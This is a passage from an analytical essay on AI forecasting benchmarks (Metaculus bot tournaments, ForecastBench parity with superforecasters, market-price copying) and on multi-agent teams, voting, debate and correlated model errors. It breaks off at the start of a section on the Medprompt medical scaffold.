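The 0.9 points a month is the slope of a straight line that Metaculus fits to the scores of record-setting models, plotted against their release dates, on a scale where GPT-4o scores 0. Actual progress was less even. On the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, o3 scores about 13.6. It came out eleven months after GPT-4o, so the rate over that period was about 1.2 points a month. GPT-5 came out four months later and scores almost the same as o3. A scaffold therefore loses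 its lead sooner than the average rate implies if it was built just before a jump, and later if it was built just before a pause.

The same leaderboard allows a rough check on the estimate. The simple GPT-5 bot scores about 13.7, so the five scaffolded bots would have scored roughly 19 to 25. By June 2026, ten months after GPT-5's release, the best simple bot had reached 19.5, about level with the weakest of the five but still well below the strongest. This fits a lead of six to twelve months. A newer model may already have been better, since a model gets a score only after enough questions have resolved.

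Both the estimate and this check treat points from two different sources as the same unit. A bot's peer score is lower against stronger opponents, but the opponents' average cancels out when one bot's score is subtracted from another's on the same questions. The choice of questions matters more. In Q2 2025, the professionals led the bots by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions and by 32.9 on multiple-choice questions. The gain of 5 to 11 points comes from tournament questions, while the monthly rate comes from most of the open questions on the platform. Metaculus describes the leaderboard's scale as only "roughly comparable" to tournament peer scores.

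The simple bot also gives its model a search service and averages five runs. In Bridgewater's tests, search and averaging accounted for much of the improvement over o3 alone. So nine months is the lead of an elaborate system over a simple one. The lead over a model alone should be longer, but the tournaments don't show by how much. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, with several search services and also with no search. The version without search scored below the usual version, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

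A model's settings can matter as much as a scaffold. When ranked only against other in-house bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question with high reasoning effort, which makes it work longer before answering, and 4.6 with the standard setting. That difference is within the range attributed to good scaffolding, although the gap between the two settings is smaller on the long-running leaderboard. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight such pairs that Metaculus tested.

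Several people in the field said the nine-month estimate understated the progress of scaffolded systems, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. The post adds that the estimate was itself about nine months old by then. These people may be right, but the post doesn't offer a newer measurement. Six months to a year seems a fair estimate of the lead that a handful of the best systems had over a competent simple bot in late 2025.

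### What the successful developers did

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and compares the answers with the bots' scores. Of the 39 respondents to the fall 2025 survey, 29 had won prizes. The number of research sources a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score. Winners used 1.75 sources on average, and the others used one. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, usually divided among research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results, while the others made about 7.

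Two other habits correlated with higher scores among the winners. These were capping, which means keeping every probability within fixed limits (correlation 0.48), and working out explicit base rates (0.38). Six of the top fifteen worked out base rates, compared with only 7% of the lower half of the winners.

Capping forecasts might help under logarithmic scoring because a confident error loses far more points than a confident correct forecast gains. Suppose a bot gives an event 99% instead of 95%. If the event happens, the bot gains 100 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 4 points. If it doesn't, the bot loses 100 × ln(0.05/0.01), or about 161 points. Going to 99% raises the expected score only if the event is more than about 97.5% likely. One misread question or out-of-date article can cancel the gains from dozens of correct forecasts.

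The spring 2026 survey did not confirm the findings about the last two habits. It covered 48 developers, and Metaculus calculated correlations for the 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions.

| Feature | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Model calls per question | not given | 0.20 |
| Capped probabilities | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
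| Explicit base rates | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |

Metaculus tested 33 features in spring, and four had a p-value below 0.05. One or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none of the features mattered, so Metaculus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/33. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for using GPT-5.4 in the final forecast (correlation 0.42), and it would have had to be below about 0.0015 to pass on its own. None of the 33 features was significant after the correction. The capping result from fall, with a p-value of 0.005, would not have met the 0.0015 threshold either.

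The other three features with p-values below 0.05 were checking similar questions or prediction markets (correlation with score 0.34), scraping web pages (0.33) and total hours of development (0.32). Checking similar questions or markets might help mainly because it lets the bot use a crowd's forecast. In fall, hours of development had almost no correlation with score (0.08). Bots that pushed their probabilities away from 50%, as Platt scaling did for Bridgewater, tended to score lower in spring (−0.30, just short of significance even before the correction).

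The respondents aren't a random sample, because developers had to answer the survey to collect a prize. In spring, 62% of the respondents had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating developers. If many failed bots also used several research sources and dozens of model calls, the survey would largely miss them. Money could also explain some of the correlations, since a developer who can afford more model calls can also afford a better model. Metaculus also warns that a developer who reports using a technique may not have used it well.

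The surveys give some reason to spend effort on research, since the number of sources had a positive correlation both times. They don't show which part of the winning scaffolds produced the 5 to 11 points. Bridgewater's ablations are better evidence on that, despite the problems with backtests, because they changed one part at a time.

### Against professional forecasters

The bot team improved against professionals by much more than the simple bots' slide in the rankings would suggest. In Q2 2025 the team scored −20.03, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, or about 1% less. The 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 includes zero, so the professionals' lead that spring could easily be chance.

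A change in the questions explains little of this. The spring set had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst. But applying the bots' Q2 2025 scores for each question type to the spring mix still gives −18.7.

The two seasons were about nine months apart. At 0.9 points a month, better models would account for eight or nine points of the 19-point improvement. Better scaffolds could account for much of the remaining ten or so. But a 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 9 to 28 points, and at the low end better models could explain nearly all of it.

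The gap has stayed small. The bot team scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 season, whose results Wilson published on 1 December. The change since spring was far from statistically significant (p = 0.784).

Those scores are for teams, which usually do better than their members. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots also compete against human forecasters in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. Those standings were from partway through the contest, which usually has only about fifty questions. De Neufville also works with Preseen, a company that enters bots.

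Combining bots improved their score against the professional team in spring 2026. The best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between sizes. Beyond about ten bots, the score got worse until it levelled off at around fifty bots. The summer results followed the same pattern, according to Wilson. Teams of thirty or more did worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

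This follows from how Metaculus builds the teams. It adds bots in order of their scores on a separate set of questions, so each new member has a worse record than those before it. On yes-or-no questions the team's forecast is the median, which moves toward a typical bot's forecast as the team grows, and the typical bot is much worse than the top ten. A weaker forecaster can still improve a team if it makes different mistakes. But dozens of the bots in the larger teams are Metaculus's own and share a prompt and usually a news service, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. For future tests, Metaculus suggests choosing strong bots that complement each other instead of adding the next one on the leaderboard.

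## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, which supplied the questions for Bridgewater's main backtest, is a live public test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases 500 new questions about future events every two weeks. When *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced the test, expert forecasters were significantly more accurate than the best language model (p = 0.01). In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. Both bare models and elaborate systems take part, so ForecastBench also provides another measure of what engineering adds.

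### Questions, leaderboards and scores

Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A typical one is whether a share price will be higher in 30 days than it is now. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Many of these concern one-off events. The institute supplies the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, or the crowd's forecast in the case of Metaculus, which is not a market.

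The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) describes two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tracks models without tools or scaffolding. The tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, including tools, fine-tuning and ensembles, and new entries appear on it after 50 days. It also lists some bare models that see the market price in their prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that models on the baseline leaderboard don't see the price. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

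Both use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Higher is better. Always saying 50% scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70.

Entrants answer different sets of questions, so the institute first adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For example, if the market price is 60%, a system forecasts 70%, and the event happens, the squared error is 0.09 for the system and 0.16 for the market. The adjusted score is therefore −0.07. A negative score means the system beat the market, and a forecaster who submitted the market price would get zero. Before converting the result to the index, the institute adds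 back the market's average squared error over all resolved market questions.

### Cassi's system and bare models

Cassi AI, a forecasting company, has one of the highest-ranked systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how it worked in late 2025. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. The system retrieves articles and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives a final probability. On market questions, if this probability differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

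Checking the market, the last step, improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The best score on the benchmark had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so this gain was equal to seven or eight months of progress at that rate. Cassi does not use Platt scaling or any similar correction because it finds that current models are already well calibrated.

xAI, the maker of Grok, took a much simpler approach. It gave Grok 4.20 the question and its standard search and coding tools, ran it eight times and averaged the forecasts. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reproduces the tournament leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which the two systems were almost level:

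| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 63.9 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Cassi | 61.5 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, bare, with market price | 61.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 with tools | 61.8 | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5, bare, with market price | 61.3 | 74.5 | 67.2 |

Cassi's system beat the best bare model, Gemini 3 Pro, by 0.1 points. Gemini 3 Pro was newer than the two models inside Cassi's system, so the comparison understates what the pipeline added. GPT-5 is a better baseline because Cassi's system used it, and the system beat it by 0.7 points. Kučinskas and colleagues found that the record score rose by 2.4 points in a year, or 0.2 a month, so 0.7 points is a lead of three or four months. Even that lead may be due to chance, because when Murphy compared the two on the same 400 questions, Cassi scored 70.8 and GPT-5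 scored 70.2, which was not a significant difference.

The gap looks much larger when the bare model isn't given the price. In August 2026, a newer version of Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions. Dominus found that the institute's bare models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Giving a model the price closes about two thirds of the 25-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the models' age, since the medians include some from as far back as 2024.

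Other evidence also suggests a short lead. On a backtest by FutureSearch, another forecasting company, its system had a Brier-type score of 0.116 in summer 2026, and Claude Opus 5, working as an agent with a fixed collection of web pages, scored 0.120. The previous Claude model scored 0.132, so one model upgrade improved the score by three times the system's lead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models about six months behind specialised systems, but gives no calculation.

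### A published method that did better in a backtest

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), scored 73.8 on the same 400 questions, a large lead of 3.0 points over Cassi. Murphy describes BLF in full, while Cassi and most of the other leading entrants keep the details of their systems private.

Many forecasting agents add each search result to an ever longer prompt. BLF instead has the model keep a short record containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, the model updates this record and then chooses its next action. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after searches showed that the US president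 had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It finished at 28% after further research showed that WorldAtlas used fixed images, which take a long time to update. The site did not make the change in time.

BLF runs this process five times and averages the results on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). It then applies a version of Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each question source, though this correction did not significantly change the overall score.

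Murphy tested the parts on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without showing it market prices:

| Change to BLF | Effect on Brier Index |
|---|---|
| No search and no other tools | −5.6 |
| No search | −4.6 |
| All searches at once instead of one after another | −3.8 |
| No running record of evidence | −3.0 |
| Kimi, a weaker model, in place of Gemini | −3.0 |

At 0.2 points a month, 5.6 points would be more than two years of progress, which is hard to reconcile with Cassi's lead of a few months over GPT-5. The difference is partly because Cassi and GPT-5 both saw the market price, which already reflects much of what a search would find. When Murphy supplied the price, the scaffold's gain on market questions fell from about 9 points to 6. The rest of the difference could be because BLF has a better design, or because Gemini 3.1 Pro makes better use of a scaffold.

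The backtest may also have overstated BLF's performance. Cassi made its forecasts live in October and November 2025, but Murphy ran BLF after the outcomes were known. Murphy filtered the search results, but a later audit still found a leakage rate of about 1.5%, close to Bridgewater's estimate for the AIA Forecaster. BLF also used a newer model than Cassi did, and switching BLF to Kimi reduced its performance by as much as its entire lead. The result is good evidence that a published method can compete with private ones, but weaker evidence that it beats them. Murphy notes that ForecastBench accepts only two variants per team each fortnight, too few to test every part of a system live.

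### The July 2026 finding

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the leading systems with the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to be evidence of a real difference in accuracy. Cassi and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had used a straight-line projection to estimate that parity would come in May 2027, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026.

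Failing to find a difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good. On 6 July, the superforecasters were still first overall with 69.3, according to Lightning Rod (2026). Lightning Rod's own model, Foresight-v3, scored 67.7, which was within the superforecasters' confidence interval. That 1.6-point gap equals about eight months of progress, so an AI system could be that far behind and still count as statistically indistinguishable. The institute warned that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

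The human data are also old and limited. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of the market questions they answered have resolved, but these determine half of their overall score. None of the AI entries in the comparison answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

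The index can also give a false impression of change. In April, the superforecasters led Cassi 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August they trailed 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The market's average error, which the institute adds to everyone's score, had risen as more questions resolved. The adjusted Brier scores avoid this problem. Dominus puts them at −0.0173 for the superforecasters (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016) and −0.0220 for Cassi's new version (−0.0403 to −0.0055). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so Cassi's lead on market questions could easily be chance.

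Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the way the institute collected the human forecasts. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, while in their normal work they discuss questions and revise their answers. An earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question, compared with 16 or more on a basic job for a client. These are good reasons to think that a superforecasting team would do better than the 2024 median, but they don't show that an individual superforecaster would still beat the best AI systems.

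The April post also argues that early rankings don't last. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and shows results after about ten days. By mid-April, three of the four had dropped below them as more questions resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute says its own analysis found these early rankings fairly stable, and by July it counted 17 entries above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. But the main July finding came from the tournament leaderboard, where entries have had at least 50 days of results. A respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that with new AI entries every two weeks, some will do well by luck. This concern applies to both leaderboards.

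Live contests don't rely on an old human baseline, and they also suggest that the gap is now small. Wilson reported that Metaculus's professionals beat the top bots by an insignificant margin in summer 2026, and de Neufville shows Cassi in fourth place among humans and bots partway through that summer's Metaculus Cup.

### The market-price objection

An AI system can score well on the benchmark's market questions by copying the market price, because prices are fairly accurate. Good Judgment's April post quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the price unchanged. But anyone can look up the price for free, and copying doesn't help on questions that have no market. In the blending formula used for the AIA Forecaster, D is zero for a copied forecast because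 it never differs from the price, so mixing the two gains nothing.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better than the price, and 442 did significantly worse. This is a demanding standard, because the price in the prompt was ten days older. Submitting that older price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher, and the typical bare model scored 68.1.

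Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had done well on largely the same questions. Ninety entries were not clearly worse than the price, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two would still pass an uncorrected test by luck.

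Close agreement with the market doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will usually agree with those. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tries to measure the more important quantity, how much a forecast adds to the price. The researchers, who build forecasting systems themselves, predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities and checked how much the fit improved. For bare models across 25 rounds, the improvement was equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability. For superforecasters it was about 9%, though that comes from the single round in 2024. Systems with search and other tools did slightly better than bare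 models. The paper calls this signal fragile, but it may mean that research adds information that a larger model alone does not.

The institute has answered part of the objection. It told Dominus that the latest price is the right standard for tournament entries because they have tools and scaffolding. Under its scoring, a forecaster can also rank above the market only by being more accurate. But a system can still rank above most of its rivals by staying close to the market price. Dominus suggests marking on the leaderboard the score of a system that only copies that price, which would make this easy to see.

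The best systems probably now match the median of superforecasters working mostly alone, at least when both can see a market price. ForecastBench can't yet show whether they match a good team or how well they would do without a market price. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. On 19 November Alexander, who had recently spoken to people there, still cited the July comparison as evidence that AI had caught up. The new round would replace the two-year-old baseline, but Good Judgment's main objection will remain unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts.

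## When several AI agents do better than one

Like superforecasters, AI agents can work in teams to share evidence and correct each other's mistakes. Teams help on some tasks, but on others a single agent does better and costs less.

### Google's comparison of team designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same prompts and tools for all of them. The researchers, most of them at Google, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano up to GPT-5. A later revision of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The teams normally had three working agents, organised in one of these ways:

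- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- **Centralised:** an extra agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator runs the team, but the agents can also send each other some messages.

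The table compares two of the designs with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +81% on the finance questions means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
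| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best on the website and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6%. Every team design did worse than a single agent at fixing bugs and at Minecraft. The bug-fixing and command-line tests had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

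The finance questions suit a team because they divide easily into separate tasks. One agent can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, while a single agent has to do these things in turn and tends to do each superficially. Minecraft crafting does not divide as easily. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

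Splitting a task also loses information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a summary passed between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. With the same amount of thinking, an agent that reads everything should therefore do at least as well as a team. But *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind assume an agent's accuracy doesn't depend on how much text it is given. It also cites Meyerson and co-authors, who completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to an agent separately, something no single agent comes close to doing.

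Kim and colleagues say that all the designs had the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (small chunks of text) per task, but the budgets seem to have been only loosely matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take a total of 27, and the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns on average. The extra work should have helped the teams, so the results where they did worse than a single agent are stronger evidence than those where they did better.

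### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues used records of each run to estimate how much errors grew as the agents worked. Relative to a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised, 5.1 in hybrid and 4.4 in centralised. They explain that an orchestrator catches mistakes before combining the results, and debating agents can catch each other's, but independent teams have no such check. Agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Hybrid teams also added errors by misreading messages and clashing over who should do what, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

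The factor of 17.2 estimates the extra work that errors create, not the increase in wrong answers, and it is hard to interpret for agents that never communicate. On average, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%. The independent design is also a poor guide to ordinary ensembles, because it has no vote or average to cancel out individual mistakes.

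### When the single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less when the single agent was already doing well. In the equation they fitted to their results, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect falls to zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to make things worse. On the bug-fixing and command-line tests, this rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and test.

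The exact threshold is doubtful, because decentralised teams gained on office work, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time. The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks. When the researchers allowed for this, the −0.236 coefficient was no longer significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that remained significant is the one for the single agent's success rate. That shows only that teams also do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

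Tests of three newer models on the website task fit the general pattern. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded on 45% of the tasks, and its best team on 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models had the same score on an index of general capability, so the size of the gain depended on how good the model was at this task. Picking the best of four teams after the fact exaggerates the gains somewhat, and GPT-5.2's gain of three points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. If the pattern holds, a team design loses its lead when a new model can do most of the task alone.

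### Why more votes can lower accuracy

A much simpler way to use several agents is to ask them all the same question and take the most common answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding votes can make the result worse, even if every vote is independent.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the easier half correctly and a 45% chance for each of the harder half. One call is right 67.5% of the time on average. If three independent calls vote, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single call is right. That is 97.2% for the easier questions and 42.5% for the harder ones, for an average of 69.9%.

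| Number of votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.425 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.407 | 0.699 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.660 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.156 | 0.578 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Voting makes the model's most likely answer win more often, which raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where it is wrong. At first, the gains on easier questions outweigh the losses on harder ones. By five votes, the model gets almost all the easier questions right, and further votes mainly make its mistakes on the harder questions more consistent.

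When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win a large vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is more likely than any other single answer. In one of the fact-checking questions that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, the correct answer had a probability of 34% and a wrong one 56%, so a large vote would almost always fail. Across all 500 questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. According to their slides, 47% of a set of physics questions were hard, meaning that a wrong answer was more likely than the correct one, so a very large vote would get only about 53% right. Fewer of these questions would be hard for a newer model, but votes would still go wrong on those that were.

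Averaging forecasts doesn't have this problem, and neither do tasks where software can test each answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

Asking the same model again can't correct a mistake it usually makes, but asking different models might, if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a separate group from the one at Google) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

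Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company. Their regression for the first leaderboard implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

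Some of this agreement may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These are extreme cases, but faulty questions would make models, especially good ones, look more alike in their errors than they are.

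Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what the overlap costs. If k models make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

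A majority vote of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In two similar tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though nobody could know in advance which model would be best. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the question or making the output more random changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason in writing made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different developers also helped little, and the highest error correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

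Kohli's test may be unusually hard, because many of its questions are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with questions of law. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote also counts weak models' answers as much as strong models' answers, which is partly why Metaculus's largest bot teams did worse than small ones.

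### Debate against plain voting

In a debate, agents answer separately, read each other's answers and then revise their own. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared this with plain voting on 23 small open-weight models. In each debate, three copies of a model answered over three rounds, giving nine answers in total, while each vote used nine separate answers from the same model. On four tests of mathematics and knowledge, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. The difference between debate and voting was significant on only one test, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents read each other's answers.

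Across 80 teams that mixed different models, debate still scored one percentage point lower than a vote of the same models. Debate corrected many wrong majorities, mostly in the first exchange, but the additional votes were at least as useful.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, compared the accuracy and token use of debate and voting with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Debate scored 56.7%, and a vote of 16 answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. Debate also made the agents agree on wrong answers far more often. All five did so on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

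*Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, agents update their beliefs after seeing each other's answers, but shifts toward and away from the correct answer cancel out, so an agent's expected belief in it stays the same from round to round. This result depends on the agents being alike. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and co-authors proved that debate can beat voting under other assumptions. Not all experiments favour voting either, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead on average. Most of this evidence comes from small models and questions with fixed answers, so it is weaker for the strongest models and for open-ended work.

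Discussion has a clearer purpose when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case by giving five agents different parts of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote at nearly the same cost. But guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The agents rarely passed on everything they knew, and the evidence they all had from the start favoured the wrong candidate. If one agent can take in all the evidence, that is probably better than dividing it among several.

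### Many agents are not independent advisers

If a government asks ten agents, all built on one model, whether a rival could evade a proposed inspection regime, and all ten say no, that is much weaker evidence than the same answer from ten independent experts. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the highest that Kohli found between any two models, their ten answers are worth about 1.6 independent ones. The errors of copies of a single model may well be more correlated. Correlated errors also limited how much Bridgewater's forecaster gained from averaging its ten runs.

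Telling the agents to play different roles is unlikely to help much. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models personas with distinct reasoning styles, which lowered their accuracy. Making the personas more different from each other did not make the agents' first answers disagree more.

A lively debate can also be misleading. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss political and social questions. The models expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their first in more than 92% of cases. An official who read the transcripts might think the conclusion had survived serious criticism, when the models had mostly argued as instructed and kept their original answers.

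Giving the agents different documents, giving them a reliable way to test each other's claims, or consulting people is more likely to help. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same kinds of questions, about twice as many as the nine models.

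## Medical diagnosis systems and the models that overtook them

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) described Medprompt, a scaffold that raised GPT-4's score on a medical exam from 81.7% to 90.2% without retraining the model. Ten months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored about 95% without Medprompt. Microsoft, where most of the Medprompt researchers worked, has since built a more ambitious system that orders tests and diagnoses difficult cases.

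### How Medprompt worked

The exam, MedQA, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The best earlier score was 86.5%, from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine.

Medprompt starts with a separate set of practice questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 answers each one and writes out its reasoning. Medprompt stores the reasoning only if the answer is right, though this can include bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

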